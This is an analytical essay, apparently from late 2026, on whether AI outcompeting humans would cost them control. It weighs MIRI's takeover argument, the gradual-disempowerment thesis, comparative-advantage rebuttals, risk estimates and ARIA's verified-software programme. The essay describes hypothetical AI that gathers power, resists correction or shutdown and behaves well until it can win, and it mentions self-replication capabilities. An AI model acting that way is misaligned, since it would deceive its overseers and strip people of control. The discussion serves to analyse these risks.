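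The benchmark results among the six questions are also not fully independent of one another. If faster training of reasoning models raised scores in both mathematics and programming, forecasters who did not expect it made one mistake that affected several results. That mistake is most informative about tasks a computer can check. Forecasters erred by much less, 1.7 percentage points, on the share of work that AI assists, whereas Dalrymple's forecast requires machines to do more than half of the work themselves.

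Most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by the end of 2026. That is weak evidence that they understand the economy better than they understand AI, or that they should be trusted when they predict modest effects in 2030, because they would have been correct so far whether or not Dalrymple turns out to be right. If the share of working hours that AI saves were doubling every 12 months and on course to reach half by January 2031, it would still be only about 3 per cent today.

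## Whether being outcompeted would cost humans control

Dalrymple's forecast was part of a larger warning. He told The Guardian that machines would outcompete people in the domains people need to dominate to keep control of their civilisation. But a machine can beat people at a task without gaining any power over them, as pocket calculators did at arithmetic. Dalrymple gave only part of the argument needed to show that being outcompeted would lead to losing control.

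### The steps of the warning

His argument seems to run as follows.

1. AI systems will do all the work by which people get things done in the world, and do it better. Dalrymple stated this as the development to worry about.
2. That work includes the domains that people must dominate to stay in control. He stated this but did not list the domains. The economy, security, scientific research and government administration are plausible candidates, though that list is an interpretation.
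3. Machines will therefore outcompete people in those domains. He stated this too, without a hedge.
4. People who lose those competitions lose control of their civilisation. He took this for granted, so the reason for it has to come from elsewhere.

The five-year forecast is not enough to support this argument, because it covers most economically valuable tasks and the argument requires all of them, or at least those that matter for control. If machines did 60 per cent of paid work, the other 40 per cent could still include commanding soldiers, judging court cases and running the companies that own the machines. The forecast supports the argument only if AI also takes over those jobs, either early or by continuing to improve after it has taken over most other work.

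The final step, from being outcompeted to losing control, is the hardest to defend. Humans could lose control because AI systems take power to pursue their own goals, or because institutions stop needing people and so stop serving them. Dalrymple's words fit either explanation.

### AI systems with goals of their own

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has studied this danger for two decades, makes the best-known case that AI systems will take power. MIRI's *The Problem*, first published in early 2025, starts from what customers want AI to do, such as finishing long projects. To do that, an AI has to keep pursuing its objective when its first plans fail. MIRI compares this to Stockfish, a chess program that changes its tactics when an opponent blocks it but keeps playing to win.

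In MIRI's view, developers cannot choose that objective precisely, because they train a model by rewarding certain behaviour, which many different goals could produce. MIRI gives the example of human evolution, in which natural selection favoured people who ate well and gave them a taste for sugar and fat. That taste helped them eat well until they invented junk food.

More resources and influence would help an AI achieve almost any objective, and being switched off would make that hard. An AI with the wrong objective would therefore have reason to gather power and resist correction, even if it had no hostility toward people. If it thought 10,000 times as fast as a person, it would do nearly 200 years of human thinking every week. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of human extinction above 90 per cent unless governments intervene aggressively.

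The argument depends heavily on the claim about training, which is hard to test. MIRI points out that an AI too weak to win a conflict would do best to behave well until it could win one, so good behaviour in today's models is weak evidence of how stronger ones would behave. That is a reason for caution, but it also means that almost no test result could count against the theory. MIRI is also describing AI that far surpasses people at everything, which goes well beyond doing most paid tasks. The UK's AI Security Institute has found that advanced models are getting better at the steps an AI would have to take to copy itself to other computers, but it considers such attempts unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions.

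Dalrymple puts the chance that AI development ends badly at 5 to 8 per cent, which makes him far less pessimistic than MIRI. Since he also expects machines to outcompete people in every domain that matters, he must think that being outcompeted usually doesn't end in disaster.

### Institutions that no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control even if no AI ever tried to take it. One of its co-authors, Nora Ammann, now leads the programme that Dalrymple started at ARIA.

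People steer institutions deliberately, for example by voting or boycotting a company, but also without trying, because institutions can't function without human labour. A government that let its people starve would soon run out of soldiers, tax officials and taxpayers. Kulveit and colleagues think we underestimate this dependence because no society has ever existed without it.

Companies depend on people as both workers and customers. About 60 per cent of American GDP goes to pay for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of GDP. Companies mostly make what people want because people have earned the money to buy it. If AI replaces their labour, that money goes to whoever owns the AI. Companies then have less reason to make what workers want and more reason to make what other companies and their AI systems need, such as data centres.

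Humans could lose control without anyone intending it. Suppose two suppliers use the same AI to set prices, but one requires a manager to approve every change. If approval takes a day, that supplier's prices will always be a day behind its rival's, and it will have to drop the approval or lose customers. Kulveit and colleagues expect this pressure to spread from routine tasks to decisions about hiring and investment. Employers that use AI instead of human workers also avoid payroll taxes and minimum wage requirements. And people who expect AI to take over an occupation have less reason to train for it, which leaves employers more dependent on AI.

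Wages might fall too late to give much warning. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise while AI takes over the first tasks, then collapse shortly before machines can do everything.

At first, people might lose influence without becoming poorer. They could live well on dividends or government payments while AI systems made most decisions about what the economy produced. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, people would struggle to meet basic needs because AI-run businesses would outbid them for land and energy.

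Governments need people to pay taxes, serve in the army and police, and apply the law, and those people can refuse to cooperate. Kulveit and colleagues compare the future they fear to countries that live on oil revenue, where governments can ignore citizens whose taxes they don't need. A government that raised 90 per cent of its revenue from AI companies would lose little revenue by neglecting its schools. If machines also did the work of its police, it would not have to worry about officers refusing to fire on a crowd.

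Culture is the hardest part of the argument to measure. Until now, ideas have spread only through living people, so an ideology that ruined its followers tended to die out with them. AI systems could keep spreading such an ideology, and make it more persuasive, whatever happened to its followers.

These institutions may not keep one another in check, because fixing one can weaken another. A government can make up for lost wages by taxing AI profits and paying everyone an income, but its citizens then depend on the state for their living, and it no longer needs them for revenue. The companies that profit from AI can also spend some of their money lobbying against limits.

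Building AI that does exactly what its owner wants would not keep humans in control, because a pricing system, a lobbyist's assistant and a police drone could all follow their instructions perfectly while people outside the organisations using them lost influence. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring how much influence people still have, requiring human oversight of critical decisions and taxing AI revenue. They expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps, since companies will try harder to get around a limit the more money it costs them.

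Oil states are probably the best historical evidence for this mechanism, but they show that it isn't inevitable. Norway grew rich on oil and stayed democratic, probably because its institutions were strong before the money arrived. But even the richest oil state needs human police and officials, so no country has yet tested the whole argument.

### Comparative advantage and the work left for people

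Some economists reply that people could keep their jobs even if machines were better at everything. They cite comparative advantage, the principle that two parties gain from trade when each does the work for which it gives up the least other output.

Suppose a machine can write 100 reports or settle 10 customer disputes in an hour, while a person can write one report or settle one dispute. The machine is faster at both, but in the time it takes to settle a dispute, it could write 10 reports, while the person could write only one. If machine time is scarce, the machine should write the reports and the person should settle the disputes.

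In the same example, the machine takes six minutes to settle a dispute that takes the person an hour, so no employer will pay the person more for that hour than six minutes of machine time costs. The most the person can earn is $50 an hour if machine time costs $500 an hour because demand for it is enormous, and 20 cents an hour if machine time costs $2.

Econlib's *AI and Comparative Advantage* describes a 2025 model by Restrepo in which wages also converge on the cost of the computing power needed to replace the worker. Even the economist Noah Smith, who wrote a well-known defence of the idea, stresses in Noahpinion's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* that such jobs are possible, not certain. *On Comparative Advantage and AGI* points out that comparative advantage doesn't guarantee enough jobs for everyone who wants one, or a wage above any particular level.

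MIRI objects that trade protects the weaker party only while the stronger one gains more by trading than by using force. People did not keep trading with horses after the car was invented. Unlike horses, people own property and make laws, but Kulveit and colleagues expect those protections to weaken too.

A better reason for optimism applies if machines do most work but not all of it. As machines make some things cheap, people spend more of their income on what machines still can't do. AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* (2026) gives the example of farming, which employed 80 to 90 per cent of American workers in the 18th century and now employs less than 2 per cent. Over the same period, real income per worker has grown about 25-fold, and workers still receive about two-thirds of national income.

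By this reasoning, workers could be better off even if Dalrymple's five-year forecast came true, provided they could move into the remaining jobs. They would gain most if AI were far cheaper than people, because slightly cheaper machines would take jobs without lowering prices much. The argument fails under full automation, when nearly all the income would go to the machines' owners, as AI Frontiers acknowledges.

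People might keep some work even then, because customers want a person to do it. Computers have been able to beat the world's best chess players since the late 1990s, but audiences still watch people play. A dying patient may want the company of someone who can feel for them, not just something that behaves kindly. Many people also think it would be wrong to let a machine sentence a criminal or decide to fire a weapon, even if it did so well.

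These preferences and moral rules may not last. Someone who prefers a human doctor might change their mind if the machine were far more likely to save their life. A rule that judges must be human because humans judge better will lose its justification if machines come to judge better. The rule is more likely to survive if people believe that only a human has the right to pass sentence, whatever the results.

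Whether humans keep control depends heavily on which jobs they keep. A society could employ millions of chess players and companions and still let machines run its courts and army. Human judges would offer little protection if they approved whatever a machine recommended. Even a guaranteed job gives people leverage only if a strike would hurt their employers, and employers would lose little from a strike by people whose work was worth 20 cents an hour.

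### Controlling machines that perform better

People often control others who are more skilled than they are. Shareholders can dismiss chief executives, patients can refuse surgery and elected ministers can overrule generals. Owners, voters and courts might control more capable AI in the same way.

Recent events give this objection some support. In November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways even though, by the company's own figures, they crash far less than human drivers. In June, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Shortly before the suspension, the institute's expert panel gave a 50 per cent chance that the United States, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030.

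But a minister can overrule a general only because other officers can explain what is wrong with the general's plan. If only an AI could judge an AI's plan, the minister would have to trust one machine to check another. To keep control, people must also be able to manage without the machines after switching them off. When Waymo's cars left the freeways, passengers could take an ordinary taxi, but a hospital that had let most of its clinical staff go could not manage without AI for a week.

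MIRI expects shutting AI down to become more costly as the economy comes to depend on it. Rivalry between countries is another deterrent, since any move to slow American companies could give China an advantage, as Axios' *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* (2026) notes. People can probably keep control over machines that outperform them, but only if they keep paying for staff who could take over and experts who could judge the machines' work, even when competitors do without both.

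### Obedient or benevolent AI

MIRI could be wrong about training, and developers might succeed in making AI that obeys its users or cares about people. Dalrymple is fairly optimistic about AI's values, which may explain why he puts the chance of a bad outcome so low.

Obedient AI would answer MIRI's argument but not the one about institutions, because it would serve the same competing firms and governments. It could make matters worse, since an army that never disobeys removes a check on whoever commands it. AI that cared about people might refuse an unjust order, as a human officer might, but people would then depend on the AI's judgement. Even if it treated them well, they would have lost control, which is what Dalrymple warned about.

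### Time for institutions to adapt

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change society gradually, as earlier technologies did, so that institutions have time to adjust. They want governments to concentrate on resilience, the ability to absorb harm and recover from it. They also think drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

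Adoption has been slow so far, with AI saving about 2 per cent of American working hours. Institutions may have many years to adapt after 2031 if Dalrymple is right only about what machines can do, but they will have very little time if machines are actually doing most of the work by then.

The mechanism Kulveit and colleagues describe needs no sudden change, so a slow pace does not refute their argument. A slow pace helps only if people use the time to protect their influence. Jedlička (2026), a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that many would try. Jedlička objects that gradual scenarios include feedback that makes the damage worse but none that limits it. These scenarios describe a society sliding towards catastrophe with almost no organised opposition, which would be unusual in history.

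Farm labourers mounted such opposition in England's Swing riots of 1830, when they burned buildings and destroyed the threshing machines that had taken their winter work. AI Frontiers notes that the unrest added to the pressure for the Great Reform Act of 1832, which began to extend the vote, though to the middle class and not to the labourers.

Kulveit and colleagues consider resistance, but they expect a firm or country that holds back to fall behind those that don't. They also expect AI surveillance and policing to make protest less effective. The rioters of 1830 had leverage that future protesters might lack, because landowners still needed them for the harvest and the government needed human soldiers to stop them. If Jedlička's criticism is right, the outcome is harder to predict, but not necessarily safer. Jedlička expects serious social conflict, and thinks that the expectation of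 very advanced AI could disrupt societies before the AI arrives.

### Estimates of the danger

Published estimates of the danger range from a fraction of 1 per cent to near certainty, partly because people are estimating different things. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) explains that some people use "doom" to mean human extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control.

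The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that the institute's expert panel gave a 0.3 per cent chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2030 and 2 per cent by 2050. The panel counts an event as a catastrophe if it kills more than a tenth of the world's population, or more than 800 million people, within five years.

The institute contrasts these figures with a 25 per cent estimate by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, which it describes as the chance of human extinction within the next few decades. But when Amodei was asked for his estimate of doom in September 2025, he gave a 25 per cent chance that things go "really, really badly", according to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025). That could include outcomes in which most people survive.

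A survey of 272 experts used a much lower threshold. Its full paper, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), counts more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses as a catastrophe. The experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least a 10 per cent chance each of catastrophic outcomes within five years, according to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*. A widespread software failure could cause $100 billion in losses without threatening anyone's control of society.

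| Who made the estimate | Event | When | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | AI-related deaths of over 10% of people within five years | By 2030 | 0.3% |
| The same experts | The same event | By 2050 | 2% |
| The same experts, if AI progress is rapid | The same event | By 2030 | 1% |
| The same experts, if AI progress is rapid | The same event | By 2050 | 5% |
| Four AI models (median forecast) | AI causes the deaths of at least 10% of people | By 2050 | 6% |
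| The institute's experts | AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | By 2050 | 62% |
| 272 experts in the MIT survey | Over 1 million deaths or $100 billion in losses, for each of 18 risks | Within five years | At least 10% |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | AI kills all humans | Within a decade | Over 10% |
| Geoffrey Hinton, AI pioneer | AI causes human extinction | No date | 10–20% |
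| Dario Amodei | Things go "really, really badly" | No date | 25% |
| MIRI's research leaders | Human extinction, without aggressive government action | No date | Over 90% |

The panel's estimates for rapid progress are the most relevant to Dalrymple's forecast. In that scenario, AI matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, which is more than he predicted. The panel thought a catastrophe by 2050 was five times as likely under rapid progress as under slow progress, and a catastrophe by 2030 more than 12 times as likely. In every scenario, the experts thought most of the risk came after 2030, so reaching January 2031 safely would be little evidence of who was right.

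Even the definitions that the panel and Hubinger used leave out much of what Dalrymple warned about, because people could live comfortably but have no say in how machines ran the world, without anyone having died. Another of the panel's forecasts comes closer to measuring a loss of control. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert sees a roughly 25 per cent chance that at least two of eight large democracies, including the United States, India and the UK, will become authoritarian by 2040. This would fit the argument that governments with powerful AI need their citizens less, although democracies can fail for many other reasons.

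### Whether reliable AI will arrive in time

Dalrymple told The Guardian that nobody should assume advanced AI systems are reliable, and that the science needed to make them reliable was unlikely to arrive in time. Evidence from late 2026 mostly supports him, at least for general-purpose AI.

The models that Epoch AI tested in November fell short of its standard for employees and judged their own work poorly, so firms can't rely on them to catch their own mistakes. The science is even less advanced for AI far more capable than people. In September, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that there was still no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. There may also be less time to find one if METR is right that Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast as before.

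Waymo's record suggests a way to get reliable AI without waiting for a new science, but the method is harder to apply to general models. The company was able to compare its cars' crashes with those of human drivers over a very long distance. Because the cars do one job, their past performance is a fair guide to how they will perform in future. AI companies replace their general models every few months, and customers keep finding new uses for them, so one model's good record is a much weaker guide to how the next will perform.

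In May 2026, ARIA listed as an open question whether it should assume that frontier models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030, close to the end of Dalrymple's five-year forecast.

### What ARIA's revised programme can protect

If people can't make AI reliable in time, Dalrymple's fallback is to limit the damage. ARIA's revised plan for Safeguarded AI, which Ammann wrote in May 2026, takes this approach. The agency had hoped to build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind a gatekeeper. It now thinks countries are less likely to agree on this in time, so it is trying to make society harder to harm.

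ARIA is paying for tools that would let large groups of AI agents write software and prove that it meets its specification. For example, engineers might specify that a water pump's controller must never let the pressure exceed a safe limit. AI agents would write the controller, build a mathematical model of the pump and search for a proof. A small program that the engineers already trust would then check the proof. Checking a proof is usually quick even when finding it can be extremely hard, so the engineers would not have to trust the AI that found it.

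They would still have to trust the specification and the model of the pump. If nobody had specified that the pump must not run dry, a controller with a valid proof could still burn out the motor. ARIA therefore also funds tools to help people examine specifications and find what they have missed.

The programme is starting with cybersecurity. In an earlier American military research programme, verified software withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a helicopter built to carry a crew, which showed that the method could work. Proving large programs correct has taken too much human effort for most uses, but ARIA expects AI to reduce that effort sharply. ARIA hopes to move on to systems such as power grids, medical devices and supply chains, although the programme ends in late 2027.

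Verified software would help protect a power grid from a break-in by an AI system, or by a criminal using one, but it would not help accountants whose employers no longer needed them or citizens whose government no longer needed their taxes.

The programme could even speed up that displacement. The cost of checking AI's work is one of the main things that keep people in jobs, and that cost largely disappears where an automatic proof can do the checking. ARIA wants AI to operate in areas that now require human oversight at every step. But Dalrymple estimates that tasks with a single provably correct answer make up only a small part of GDP, so the effect might be limited.

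Ammann's plan does raise the wider question of whether institutions can absorb the new technology without losing the means by which people keep them roughly aligned with human interests. *Gradual Disempowerment* raises the same concern. ARIA has invited research on this, and on how groups of people with different preferences can agree on acceptable risks, but it has not yet found a way to protect people's influence that is as concrete as a proof that a pump is safe.
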